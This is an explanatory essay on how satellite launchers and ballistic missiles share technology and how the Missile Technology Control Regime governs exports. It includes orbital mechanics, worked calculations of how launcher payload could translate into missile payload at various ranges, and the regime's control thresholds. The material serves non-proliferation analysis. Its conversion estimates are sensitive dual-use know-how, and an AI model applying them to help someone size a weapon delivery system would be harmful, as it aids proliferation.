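# Satellite launchers and ballistic missiles: controlling a technology with both civilian and military uses

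## What are satellite launchers and ballistic missiles, and why is their overlap a problem?

A satellite launcher, usually called a "space launch vehicle" (SLV) in official documents, is a rocket that carries a payload fast enough to stay in orbit around the Earth. A ballistic missile is a weapon that fires its rocket engines for the first minutes of flight and then coasts unpowered to its target. One with a range of more than 5,500 km is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Launchers and missiles descend from the same wartime German weapon and still use much the same engines, structures and guidance. A country that learns to build one has therefore done much of the work needed to build the other. Since the 1980s, the leading rocket-building states have tried to limit the spread of missiles without denying other countries access to space.

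### How a rocket works

A rocket accelerates by expelling gas at high speed, which pushes the rocket in the opposite direction. It makes the gas by burning fuel. The air at high altitude has too little oxygen for burning, so the rocket carries oxygen in a second chemical, the oxidizer. Fuel and oxidizer together are the propellant. A liquid-propellant rocket stores them in separate tanks and pumps them into a combustion chamber. For a solid-propellant rocket, the manufacturer mixes them beforehand into a plastic mass and casts it inside the casing. The best liquids give more push per kilogram than solids do, and a computer can throttle a liquid engine or shut it off by closing valves. A solid motor is very hard to stop once lit, but it can stand loaded for long periods and fire at short notice. According to *Long Range Missiles*, an overview by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation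 group, armed forces tend to prefer solids for missiles and space agencies liquids for launchers, though the same engine can power either.

NASA's *Rocket Parts* groups a rocket's hardware into four systems: structure, propulsion, guidance and payload. The payload, a satellite on a launcher or a warhead on a missile, is small compared with the rest of the rocket. Brian Weeden noted in *A space launch vehicle by any other name…* (The Space Review, 2009) that structure and fuel often make up more than 90 per cent of a launcher's weight.

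That ratio is why long-range rockets have stages. An engine strong enough to lift a heavy rocket off the ground is heavy, and the rocket has to accelerate that weight too. For ranges beyond a few thousand kilometres, the practical solution is to drop the first engine and its empty tanks and light a smaller second engine higher up, according to *The Proliferation of Delivery Systems*, a 1993 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Changing stages is one of the hard parts because it often happens above the atmosphere, where fins have no air to work against, and a rocket that separates badly can start to tumble.

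Guidance means steering during the burn and ending the burn at the right moment. In an example from OTA, a missile with a range of 1,000 km might be gaining 100 metres per second every second near the end of its burn. If a valve closes a quarter of a second late, the missile ends up 25 metres per second too fast and overshoots its target by about 17 km. Launching a satellite takes the same care, since too little thrust can drop it back to Earth and too much can leave it in a useless orbit.

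### Orbit, and falling short of it

An object in orbit is always falling, but it never lands because it moves forward so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it drops. Orbits and the paths of missile payloads are both ellipses, but part of a missile payload's ellipse runs through the Earth. Engineers express the difference as the speed the rocket gives its payload by the time the engines stop, divided by the speed needed to orbit at that height. The Space Review article calls this ratio Q. If Q is below 1, the payload comes back down. Every satellite launcher, by definition, can reach a Q of at least 1.

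How far below 1 a missile sits depends on its range. For a round Earth without air, ordinary mechanics gives the lowest speed *v* that will cover a given distance:

(*v* / *v*₀)² = 2*s* / (1 + *s*)

Here *v*₀ is the speed of an orbit at ground level, about 7.9 km per second, and *s* is the sine of half the angle between launch site and target, measured from the Earth's centre. A range of 1,000 km needs about 3 km per second, which agrees with OTA's figure and is 38 per cent of orbital speed. A range of 5,500 km, where ICBMs begin, needs 77 per cent, and 10,000 km needs 91 per cent. A true ICBM is therefore close to being a satellite launcher, unlike a short-range missile.

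The space historian David Baker, interviewed in DW's *A shared history* (2017), gave a larger gap in speed. He put the peak speed of an ICBM travelling 10,000 km at 18,000 to 20,000 km/h, against at least 28,000 km/h for a low satellite. The missile figure looks too low, as the formula gives nearly 26,000 km/h for that distance. His main point, that a builder can trade weight for speed, still holds. In his example, a rocket that carries a two-ton warhead between continents could put a satellite of perhaps one ton into orbit with little change except to its guidance.

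One of the main engineering differences between a ballistic missile and a satellite launcher is that the missile's warhead must survive re-entry. It comes back through the atmosphere at several kilometres per second, and the air in front of it grows hot enough to destroy it. The warhead therefore travels inside a heat-shielded body called a re-entry vehicle, which a satellite on its way to orbit doesn't need. One type of re-entry vehicle has a coating that burns off gradually and carries the heat away, but uneven burning pushes the vehicle off course. Another type is blunt, so it slows down early and heats less, but it drifts some kilometres from its target.

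### Dual-use technology and export control

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. The term covers finished machines, parts, materials, factory equipment and skills. For example, a mill that rolls metal for oil pipelines can also roll it for missile casings. United Nations inspectors had such a mill destroyed in Iraq in 1992, along with equipment for mixing solid propellant.

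Governments usually control such technology through export licensing. Each government lists the goods, software and know-how that concern it, and a firm must apply for a licence to export anything on the list. Officials consider who the buyer is and what the item is for, then grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. A refusal achieves little if a competitor in another country makes the sale, so supplier states coordinate their controls. For rockets, they do this mainly through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group founded in 1987 whose members apply common guidelines through their own national laws. OTA judged missile technology harder to control than nuclear technology, because more countries can supply missile parts and fewer of the parts have only a military use.

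### One machine, 1944 to the early 1960s

Germany's V-2 was the first ballistic missile to enter service. Its first target, in September 1944, was newly liberated Paris, according to *The technical side of missiles*, a chapter of a European course on non-proliferation. The V-2 carried a ton of explosive up to about 300 km and rose to roughly 80 km on the way. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which compares how states have tried to control many kinds of weapon, takes 80 km as the height at which a rocket becomes a space technology, so by that measure the V-2 already reached the edge of space.

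The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, made the connection between missiles and satellite launchers obvious. Soviet engineers tested it as a missile in August 1957, and on 4 October a modified R-7 put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Vaynman and Volpe call the missile operational from August 1957, while *The technical side of missiles* puts its entry into service in February 1959. The later date is more believable, because US analysts still had no evidence of operational launch sites near the end of the decade, according to a *National Intelligence Estimate* published in the State Department's historical records. If the later date is right, the R-7 launched a satellite about sixteen months before it entered military service.

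Americans understood Sputnik as news about missiles. *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program* (Richelson, 2015) records that Senator Stuart Symington called it "proof of growing Communist superiority in the all important missile field". A rocket that can orbit a satellite has the speed to reach another continent, so Symington was right to connect the launch to missiles, though a single launch was weak evidence of superiority. Intelligence analysts made the same connection more carefully. The estimate that found no launching sites also combined data from missile tests and space launches to work out how the Soviet ICBM was built, which makes sense only if both used the same rocket.

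The United States also built its early satellite launchers from missiles, partly by accident. Vaynman and Volpe write that after the missile race intensified in 1955, officials moved resources away from rockets intended for scientific satellites, and the civilian programme had to use adapted weapons. The first successful American satellite went up in January 1958 on Juno I, a derivative of the Redstone short-range missile. The Thor missile became the first stage of the most heavily used American launcher of the 1960s, and the last rocket of that family, the Delta II, flew until 2018. Modified Atlas ICBMs carried early capsules of Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people into space.

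Missiles and satellite launchers also shared launch sites. The Americans tested both at Cape Canaveral in Florida. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) described the Soviet site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, better known as Baikonur, as a single "ICBM and space launching rangehead".

On 5 December 1962, the US intelligence agencies issued their first estimate devoted to the Soviet space programme. They concluded that the Soviet space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities", a booster being the rocket that does the lifting. Vaynman and Volpe quote that passage, along with the estimate's quotation from a prominent Soviet scientist who said that his country made no distinction between military and civilian space projects. One scientist's remark is thin evidence, but the finding about boosters and launch sites is much firmer.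 In a declassified estimate, The Black Vault's *Soviet Space Programs* (1973), analysts still held that the early Soviet space programmes had relied entirely on boosters developed as missiles, and noted that this hardware already existed, usually worked, and kept costs down.

### The dilemma

In all these cases the missile came first and the launcher followed. Export controls arose from the opposite worry, that a state might build launchers first, or claim to be building them, and end up with missiles. Such outright conversion is rare. Vaynman and Volpe found that for many decades no country turned a satellite launcher into a missile, though a few used motors from their space programmes in weapons. Experience passes more easily from one programme to the other. A retired American missile designer told OTA that building long-range missiles always involves a considerable amount of "art", which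 documents cannot teach. According to the same OTA study, a thorough series of flight tests takes about a hundred or more experienced people and up to a dozen or more launches, as well as radars, instruments and a test range. A civilian launcher programme pays for all of this and trains the people.

Launching satellites also gives a government a public explanation for developing long-range rockets. It needs one because long-range missiles require many test flights, which other countries can detect, so they are hard to develop in secret. Satellites are a plausible reason to build rockets because they help forecast the weather, carry communications and bring prestige. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also leaves all states free to explore and use space.

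A state that wants satellites has a lawful reason to master almost everything required for a long-range missile, and a state that wants missiles can give the same reason. Early on, the two may order the same engines, materials and test equipment. Anyone who sells or regulates rocket technology therefore risks either helping to arm a buyer or shutting an honest one out of space. In *Space Power Interests*, the peace researcher Hayes (1996) expected the problem to grow. He listed several routes to a long-range missile, including building one outright, modifying an imported one and building a satellite launcher. He predicted that tighter controls on the direct routes would make the launcher route more important, above all in industrializing Asia.

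The dilemma is limited because a launcher programme mostly helps with only one part of a nuclear-armed ICBM, the rocket. Baker also listed a re-entry system and a nuclear device small and tough enough for the rocket to carry, and described each of the three as a huge technical challenge.

### Two meanings of "inseparable"

People often call launchers and missiles inseparable. One meaning is that the same knowledge and many of the same parts go into both, which is still largely true. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finds that launchers of all sizes, including the small commercial ones now in development, use many of the same or very similar technologies and major components as ballistic missiles.

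Or they may mean that the finished systems look the same, so that an observer could not tell a missile force from a space programme. Vaynman and Volpe judge that the two were hard to tell apart until about 1970 and much easier afterwards, once the superpowers had put their missiles in silos and on mobile launchers while satellites were still launched from open pads. They warn that telling them apart could become harder again, because some newer programmes, such as Iran's and North Korea's, tie the production of missiles and satellite launchers more closely together.

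Launchers and missiles share technology, but the deployed systems can be told apart. A treaty can therefore limit missiles without opening the space programme to inspection. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed limits on ICBMs and relied on their own intelligence to distinguish them from launchers. But the visible difference between a silo and a launch pad does not make launcher technology safe to export. The official who decides on a licence usually sees only an order for an item such as a valve or a propellant mixer, along with the buyer's word about what it is for.

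## How much of a satellite launcher can serve as a missile?

Most of the hardware in a satellite launcher would also work in a missile, but the finished launcher is usually a poor weapon. The MTCR (2017) circulates an *Annex Handbook*, which the US government wrote to help officials recognize controlled goods. According to the handbook, the critical differences between a launcher and an offensive missile are the payload and the intended use, so a launcher with a weapon on top and different guidance software can serve as a missile. Michael Elleman, a former UN weapons inspector then at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), took nearly the opposite view in *Iran’s Satellite Launch* in January 2019. He held that operating a launcher solves only a fraction of the problems of developing a missile. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the handbook describes what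 the rocket can physically do, while Elleman was asking whether an armed force could depend on it.

### The rocket, part by part

First-stage engines carry over most easily, because lifting a heavy rocket off the ground is the same job whether it carries a satellite or a warhead. The first stage of Iran's Simorgh launcher uses a cluster of four engines from the Nodong missile. The difficulty is often the propellant. Many launchers burn their fuel with liquid oxygen, which boils at about −183 °C, so crews have to load it shortly before launch and keep topping it up as it evaporates. Storable liquid propellants can stay in a rocket's tanks for months or years, but most are toxic and corrosive. An engine built for one pair of propellants can't burn another without modification. The builders of a launcher that uses liquid oxygen therefore learn a great deal about pumps and combustion chambers,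 but they don't get an engine that suits a modern missile.

Solid-fuel motors can stand loaded for long periods, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, reports that large-diameter ones are very difficult to make. The propellant has to set as a single mass without cracks, because a crack exposes more surface to the flame, which can raise the pressure enough to burst the casing. A space programme that can make large solid motors has therefore already done one of the hardest parts of building a long-range missile.

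Satellite launchers and ballistic missiles both need a strong, light airframe, but crews handle them differently before launch. According to the MTCR handbook, manufacturers usually ship a large rocket in pieces, and a crew assembles it near the launch site. A mobile missile lies fully assembled on a truck, often inside a canister, until a mechanism tilts it upright. Its body has to withstand rough roads while lying on its side, and a solid-fuel missile also carries all its propellant on the way. Elleman considered the size of the Simorgh's first stage, which is more than 17 metres long and weighs over 75 tonnes, ill-suited to the mobile basing that he said most ICBMs require. He overstated the requirement, since the United States keeps its land-based ICBMs in silos. A silo can also hold a bulky rocket, though an enemy can find and target the silo.

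A launcher's staging can be used in a missile almost unchanged, and even the way the two release their payloads can be similar. A missile with several warheads may carry them on a small powered platform, the post-boost vehicle, which changes its path slightly before releasing each one. A launcher uses much the same technique to place several satellites in different orbits.

A missile can also use a launcher's guidance instruments. They measure how the rocket turns and accelerates, and a computer steers it along a path loaded before launch. For a missile, the crew loads a different path. But guidance that is accurate enough for orbit may be too crude for a weapon, unless the target is as large as a city. On a round Earth without air, a speed error of 1 metre per second at the end of the burn moves the impact point of a missile with a range of 10,000 km by about 6 km. The same error in a satellite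 entering a circular orbit 400 km up changes the height of the far side of that orbit by about 3.5 km. That rarely does any harm, and many satellites can correct it with their own small engines.

### How much speed a missile saves

The formula for the lowest speed that covers a given distance, (*v* / *v*₀)² = 2*s* / (1 + *s*), comes from the geometry of ellipses. As before, *v*₀ is the 7.9 km per second of an orbit at ground level, and *s* is the sine of half the angle between launch site and target. Every ellipse has two inner points, its foci, and the distances from any point on the curve to the two foci add up to the ellipse's full length. One focus of a payload's path is the centre of the Earth. A shorter ellipse takes less energy, so the path that takes the least is the shortest ellipse through both the launch site and the target. Its second focus is the midpoint of the straight line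 between them. If *R* is the Earth's radius, the launch site is a distance *R* from the first focus and *Rs* from the second, so the ellipse is *R*(1 + *s*) long. The equation for orbital speed is *v*² = *GM*(2/*R* − 1/*a*), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Earth's mass and *a* half the length of the ellipse. Substituting *R*(1 + *s*)/2 for *a* gives the formula, since *v*₀² is *GM*/*R*.

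| Distance covered | Speed needed | Shortfall from 7.9 km/s | Greatest height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 1.7 km/s | 6.2 km/s | about 75 km |
| 1,000 km | 3.0 km/s | 4.9 km/s | about 240 km |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | 1.8 km/s | about 1,040 km |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | 0.7 km/s | about 1,320 km |

A short-range missile can reach space, but it is far too slow to stay in orbit. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* gives the rule of thumb that a missile can lift a payload to a height of about half its maximum range with that payload. A 300 km missile fired straight up would climb to about 150 km and then fall back, having reached only about a fifth of orbital speed.

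### What the spare speed is worth

A builder can exchange speed for payload. The rocket equation gives the rate:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Δ*v* is the speed that a stage adds, *u* the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ the mass when the engine lights and *m*₁ the mass when the propellant has gone. ln is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly. To double the speed it adds, a stage has to square the ratio of its full mass to its empty mass, which is why a satellite makes up such a small part of the rocket that launches it.

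A hypothetical upper stage weighs 500 kg empty, holds 4,000 kg of propellant and has an exhaust speed of 2.8 km per second. With a 100 kg satellite on top, its total mass falls from 4,600 kg to 600 kg as the propellant burns. The ratio of these masses is 7.67, so the stage adds 2.8 × ln 7.67, or about 5.70 km per second. Suppose this is just enough to bring the satellite to orbital speed.

For a target 10,000 km away, the payload needs 0.71 km per second less, so the stage has to add only 4.99 km per second, which corresponds to a mass ratio of 5.95. With the same propellant, the mass at the end of the burn can then be about 810 kg. The empty stage accounts for 500 kg of that, which leaves about 310 kg for the payload. The total mass at burnout rises by only about a third, but the payload roughly triples because the entire increase is payload.

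At 5,500 km, the same calculation gives about 840 kg. The MTCR handbook tells licensing officials to judge a launcher by the payload and range it can achieve, rather than by its maker's description. A launcher described as suitable only for satellites under 500 kg may be able to send more than 500 kg further than 300 km.

These figures are too high. The calculation ignores air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the burn. It also assumes that the lower stages would bring the upper stage to the same speed despite the heavier load. In the 10,000 km case they would have to lift an extra 210 kg, so the upper stage would start at a lower speed. If that speed were 0.1 km per second lower, the payload would fall from 310 kg to about 275 kg. The error is larger at 5,500 km because the extra load is larger. The payload also includes the re-entry vehicle, so the warhead itself would be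 lighter still.

### Why upper stages differ

Gravity affects launchers and missiles differently while their engines burn. In the last part of its climb, a launcher flies nearly level while the upper stage builds up horizontal speed. Gravity then pulls almost at right angles to the direction of travel, so it slows the rocket very little. A low-thrust engine that burns for a long time works well on this path, and it can be small and light. In *No, Iran Does Not Have an ICBM Program* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Elleman and his IISS colleague Mark Fitzpatrick called these engines ideal for satellites and poorly suited to missiles.

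A missile on the lowest-energy path to a target 10,000 km away is climbing at 22.5 degrees above the horizontal when its engine stops. At that angle, gravity takes away nearly 4 metres per second of speed each second the engine burns. A powerful upper stage that burns for one minute loses about 0.2 km per second, while a weak one that burns for five minutes loses about 1.1 km per second. The weak stage's loss is more than the 0.7 km per second that the missile saves by not going into orbit.

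The comparison is rough because real rockets change their angle as they climb, and a satellite launcher also loses some speed to gravity, mostly early in flight. Engineers could also send a missile with a weak upper stage along a flatter path and accept a shorter range. Low thrust therefore makes a launcher less efficient as a missile, but still usable. It still helps indicate what the designers intended, because anyone building an ICBM from the start would choose a stronger engine.

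### From a rocket to a weapon

A rocket that can carry a heavy enough payload fast enough still needs a warhead that survives re-entry. Without air, a payload would return to the ground as fast as it left, so a longer-range warhead, which must leave faster, also re-enters faster. Because energy grows with the square of speed, a warhead from 10,000 km away reaches the atmosphere with about 18 times as much energy per kilogram as one from 300 km away. Experience with short-range missiles therefore doesn't show whether a long-range re-entry vehicle will work, and ordinary satellite launches provide no experience of re-entry.

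Spacecraft that bring people or instruments home are a partial exception, because their builders learn to protect a payload from heat at even higher speeds. But a warhead has to come down close to its target, whereas a recovery team can find a capsule that drifts off course. A warhead that is blunt like a capsule and slows early is also easier to intercept.

Satellite launchers and missiles differ just as clearly in how quickly they must be ready to fly. Launch crews spend days or weeks preparing a satellite launcher, and they can replace a faulty part or wait for better weather. In an earlier article, *Could Iran deliver a bomb?*, Elleman asked readers to think of how often NASA had delayed a Space Shuttle launch. Armed forces need a missile that will fly at short notice in varied conditions. They also have to protect it from attack before launch, which a civilian space agency has little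 reason to worry about. Samuel Hickey, an analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, pointed out that a liquid-fuel launcher is an easy target while its crew fuels it in the open.

The first ICBMs would have failed this test too. The Soviet R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen and flew from a large open pad, but the Soviet Union still put it into service. Vaynman and Volpe note that the United States also launched its early missiles from above-ground pads and moved to hardened silos only in the mid-1960s. Fast launch and protected basing became standard as each superpower grew better able to destroy the other's missiles on the ground. A government that wanted only a few missiles, and thought its enemies would hesitate to strike first, might accept slow, exposed ones. Whether a rocket is too cumbersome to be a weapon therefore depends on the military situation as well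 as the rocket.

Testing takes the most time. Elleman estimated that a launcher turned into a missile would have to fly missile trajectories a dozen or more times before it could be considered reliable and accurate. Satellite launches can't replace all those flights, because they don't test re-entry or provide practice in firing at short notice, but Elleman accepted in an earlier article that a civilian programme could do part of the checking. He expected the Simorgh, once proven as a launcher, to need another two to five years of tests as a missile, and wrote that missile flight-test programmes rarely take less than three years in any country. Together, these estimates suggest that a proven launcher could spare its builders much of the work that comes before flight-testing, but little of the flight-testing itself.

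### Which way conversion runs

Elleman used these differences to explain why countries have often turned missiles into satellite launchers but rarely the reverse. In 2017 he wrote for the IISS that no country had converted a satellite launcher into a missile. The Congressional Research Service (2018) wrote that no country had developed an ICBM from its space-launch technology.

The engineering helps to explain the pattern. A long-range missile already reaches most of the speed that a satellite needs, and its makers have tested it under harsher conditions than a space agency requires. Turning it into a launcher mostly means giving it a lighter payload, a suitable upper stage and a new flight path. Missiles also become available when armed forces replace them. The last modified Atlas missile to serve as a launcher flew in March 1995 with a military weather satellite, according to an official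 U.S. Space Force history. To turn a launcher into a missile, engineers have to add features a missile needs and a launcher lacks, and a government with the money for that may prefer to design a missile from the start. North Korea did so, according to Elleman and Fitzpatrick in War on the Rocks, using different hardware for its ICBMs than for its satellite launcher.

But the record is weaker evidence than it looks about whether conversion is difficult, because most countries that launch satellites had missiles first and so had no reason to convert a launcher. The informative cases are the few countries that developed large rockets for space before they had long-range missiles.

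Two of the few, India and Israel, count against the broad version of Elleman's claim. Vaynman and Volpe record that both used solid motors from their space programmes to advance their long-range missiles. Elleman narrowed the claim in a 2020 paper for the IISS. Thomas Harding reports in *Iranian military satellite launchers can be retooled to handle ballistic missiles* that Elleman now held that no country had turned a *liquid-fuel* launcher into a missile, while Israel and India had converted solid-fuel ones. "Converted" may be too strong. Vaynman and Volpe describe the reuse of motors, which is less than turning a whole launcher into a weapon, and Israel says so little about its missiles that outsiders can't easily check which design came first. Even so, the motor is the largest part of a solid-fuel rocket and one of the hardest to make, so a country that can reuse it saves a lot of work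 even if the result doesn't count as a converted launcher.

The type of fuel therefore matters more than whether a rocket is called a "satellite launcher". Fabian Hinz, a missile analyst who wrote about Iran for the European Leadership Network in 2020, considered Iran's large liquid-fuel launcher too big and immobile to make a practical weapon. A large solid-fuel launcher, he wrote, could become a viable ICBM "with relative ease". That goes too far if he meant that little work would remain, since solid fuel does not solve the problem of re-entry or replace flight tests. But it does make the rocket more compact and remove the problems of fuelling and slow preparation, which were among Elleman's main reasons for doubting that launchers would become missiles.

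A launcher programme can also keep experienced engineers together when a government has forbidden the missile itself. The Open Nuclear Network's *Monitoring Iran's Solid Rocket Program from Space* suggests something like this happened in Iran after its leader limited missile range. Elleman accepted that satellite launches build experience, but denied that this experience had ever been decisive or would save Iran much time or money on an ICBM.

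US officials have given the time saved more weight. The intelligence agencies wrote in 2018, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that progress on Iran's launchers "could shorten a pathway to an ICBM". General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, was firmer in 2025, telling Congress that the work would "likely shorten the timeline", according to Army Recognition's *Is the US right to see an intercontinental ballistic missile threat*. Neither statement gives a number of years, and a programme can shorten the timeline without being decisive, so the disagreement is partly about how much time would matter. The officials have good reason to say that launcher work saves some time. Elleman's case is strongest for large liquid-fuel rockets, where the saving comes mostly from experience and shared parts, and weakest for solid-fuel rockets, where builders may be able to reuse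 whole motors.

The overlap may also be shrinking as launchers change. Sheldon (2024), in *Ballistic-missile Proliferation and the Rise of Middle Eastern Space Programmes*, argued that modern launchers have largely diverged from missiles, except in Iran and North Korea. Commercial companies now design reusable rockets that place satellites in precise orbits and carry several payloads at once, features he regarded as unnecessary or even unhelpful in a missile. This is convincing for reusability, because a rocket that saves fuel to land its first stage can carry less payload, and no missile needs to land its first stage. The other two features are weaker examples, because missiles need precise engine cutoff even more than launchers do, and a missile with several warheads also has to release them one by one.

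Sheldon himself noted that many components still have both civilian and military uses, and that the spread of launcher technology could make missiles easier to build. A missile builder might not need a complete reusable launcher but still want its guidance instruments or the machines that made its tanks, and exporters can sell these separately.

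## How do the missile export rules treat satellite launchers?

Members of the MTCR put satellite launchers in the same class as ballistic missiles. They have agreed to refuse nearly all exports of either, whatever the buyer wants the rocket for. They also say they don't mean to impede space programmes that could not contribute to missiles for weapons of mass destruction. A country building a capable launcher can hardly meet that condition, so whether a supplier approves the export depends on how much it trusts the buyer. For decades the United States was stricter than the MTCR required and refused launchers even to most fellow members. It loosened that policy in January 2025 but has been slow to update its export regulations.

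### From sharing rockets to restricting them

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States helped other countries, including India, Brazil and Pakistan, with their early rocket programmes. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by Tom Karako, a missile specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces how this policy changed. In the mid-1970s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began to ask whether missiles needed stricter treatment than other weapons. One of its studies set out two options. The United States could help only those countries that agreed to keep their rockets peaceful, or the supplier states could control exports together.

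The question became more urgent between 1978 and 1980, when South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all tested missiles. Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and in 1980 India, which had tested a nuclear device six years earlier, successfully flew its own satellite launcher. The United States first sought an agreement with the Soviet Union. In 1978 and 1979, at talks on limiting arms sales, American officials proposed putting ballistic missiles at the top of a list of "weapons of ill repute" that all countries would restrict. The two sides agreed on nothing, so the remaining option was export controls among friendly suppliers.

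President Reagan adopted that approach in a directive of 30 November 1982, which made it US policy to hinder the spread of "foreign military missile systems capable of delivering nuclear weapons". The G7 governments (the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) began talks the same year, settled the main terms by 1985 and announced the MTCR on 16 April 1987. Reagan's directive concerned military missiles, but the regime also covered launchers. Karako says this was partly because countries new to spaceflight would not, or could not, separate their launcher work from their missile work.

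A Pentagon working group that met in June 1983 chose the numbers that define the most tightly controlled rockets. Richard Speier's history of the negotiations, quoted by Karako, explains each figure. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, so the group chose 500 kg. It based the range of 300 km on Korea, the smallest region where it expected such missiles to appear. It also set an accuracy of 10 km, because a bomb about as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima would do much less damage to a spread-out city if it missed by more than that.

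The group based these figures on a crude atomic bomb carried by a short-range missile, not on what it takes to reach orbit. Almost any rocket that can launch a satellite is far more powerful than such a missile.

### Which rockets and parts fall under the rules

The MTCR has two founding documents, a short set of Guidelines and a long technical Annex. Category I of the Annex begins with complete rockets that can carry at least 500 kg over a distance of at least 300 km. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) lists satellite launchers among these rockets, along with ballistic missiles and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments to high altitude and fall back without entering orbit.

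The definitions rule out some obvious ways of avoiding the limit. "Range" means the greatest distance the rocket could cover on its best path with full tanks, regardless of how its owner plans to fly it. A sounding rocket that goes straight up and lands near its pad therefore still has a range. By the half-range rule of thumb, one that carries 500 kg to a height of 150 km could carry it about 300 km, which is roughly the limit. Officials must also take into account that a rocket can fly farther with a lighter payload, or carry a heavier one a shorter distance.

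The hypothetical upper stage with the 100 kg satellite also shows that even a small launcher can be far above the Category I threshold. The stage weighs 4,600 kg including the satellite and adds 5.7 km per second, so the lower stages must first bring it to about 2.2 km per second. Reaching a range of 300 km takes only 1.7 km per second, so the lower stages alone could carry about 4.6 tonnes further than that. This is about nine times the payload at which Category I starts. The calculation ignores air resistance, but the margin is wide. Only a very small launcher could stay below the Category I threshold, and it would still fall into Category II if its range reached 300 km.

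Category I also covers the main parts of such rockets, including stages, re-entry vehicles, guidance sets and large engines. Engines and solid motors fall into it if their total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burn time, is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. At an exhaust speed of 2.8 km per second, a motor reaches that limit with only about 390 kg of propellant. Guidance sets fall into it if their error is 3.33 per cent of the range or less, the same ratio as the Pentagon group's 10 km over a range of 300 km.

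| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rockets | Able to carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km | Other rockets with a range of at least 300 km |
| Examples of parts and equipment | Stages, re-entry vehicles, large engines, guidance sets | Propellants, pumps, motor casings, mixers, test stands |
| Usual decision on an export | Refuse, with rare exceptions | Judge case by case |
| Factories for making them | No exports "until further notice" | Judge case by case |

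Category II contains many goods with ordinary civilian uses. For example, it covers industrial mixers that can blend material in a vacuum at a controlled temperature, hold at least 110 litres and have an off-centre mixing shaft. Makers of solid propellant need these mixers.

The Annex restricts satellites less than the rockets that carry them. A government may treat small engines that steer a satellite in orbit as Category II instead of Category I if the buyer declares their use and the number sold is limited. It may do the same with re-entry vehicles for payloads other than weapons. Complete launchers and their main stages have no such exception.

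### How a government is supposed to decide

The MTCR Guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports "regardless of their purpose". A government can still approve a sale on "rare occasions", but it must first obtain a binding undertaking from the buyer's government. It must also take responsibility itself for making sure that the buyer uses the item only as promised.

The ban on exporting factories has no such exception. A country that buys a rocket factory, rather than a single rocket, can make more rockets and sell them. The ban covers only production facilities "specially designed" for Category I items, a phrase the Annex reserves for equipment that can't make anything else. A general-purpose machine tool that also suits rocket work isn't banned, though it may still need a licence under Category II.

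For any item on the list, officials weigh the buyer's missile and space programmes, the risk that it is seeking weapons of mass destruction, and how much the item would help it deliver them. They also consider the declared use, any relevant treaties and the risk of terrorists obtaining the item. If the sale could contribute to such a delivery system, the buyer's government must promise not to modify, copy or pass on the item, or change its use, without permission. A strong presumption of denial also applies to Category II goods, and to any missile, if the supplier concludes that the buyer intends to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

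That last rule depends more on judgment than the 500 kg line does. Members originally aimed only to stop nuclear-capable missiles. In 1992 they agreed to cover chemical and biological weapons too, starting in January 1993. Such weapons can weigh much less than an early nuclear bomb, which means many smaller rockets could carry them. As the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* points out, officials then had to assess what an importer intended as well as what a rocket could do.

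No international body checks these decisions. The MTCR isn't a treaty, and it has no inspectors and no penalties for a member that makes a bad sale. Members share information, and under a "no undercut" policy they agree not to sell an item that another member has refused to sell. Karako values this policy because it removes the temptation to profit from another member's restraint. The policy is still a political promise, since the Guidelines leave each export to the supplier's "sole and sovereign judgement" and no member can veto another's sale.

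US sanctions are the closest thing to enforcement. US law requires them against foreign companies and governments that export controlled items to certain countries, whether or not the exporter's country belongs to the MTCR. According to the Arms Control Association, the usual penalty is two years without US government contracts, aid or arms sales.

### The sentence about space programmes

The MTCR Guidelines are not meant to impede national space programmes or cooperation between them "as long as such programs could not contribute" to the means of delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This wording was already in the American text in the MTCR's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993).

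The words "could not" matter because they refer to capability rather than intent. A government can show, up to a point, that it does not intend to build a missile by opening its programme or signing treaties, but it can't show that a powerful rocket engine would be useless in one. The MTCR's own explanation of its rules describes launcher technology as "virtually identical" to ballistic missile technology. If that is right, almost every country that learns to build a capable launcher also learns something that could contribute to a missile, so the sentence does not protect those countries.

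It does protect other kinds of space cooperation. A country can buy a satellite, or pay a foreign company to launch one, without learning how to build the rocket. The Annex fits this reading, because its exceptions help satellites more than launchers. But the rules give almost no assurance to a government that wants to reach orbit on its own rocket.

A more generous reading of the condition is that a country's launcher could not contribute to a delivery system for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons if the country has none. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, and his CSIS colleague Clayton Swope lean towards this view. In *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (2025), they object that Washington treated new launcher programmes as weapon programmes even in states that had renounced nuclear weapons and had a good record on arms control.

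Their reading gives the sentence some practical effect, while the literal reading gives it almost no effect. But it makes the safety of a sale depend on the buyer's future policy, and a government that later decides to seek nuclear weapons will still have the rocket engineers it trained. This was a real concern when the founders were drafting the rules, because Brazil, South Africa and Iraq were working on both ballistic missiles and nuclear technology.

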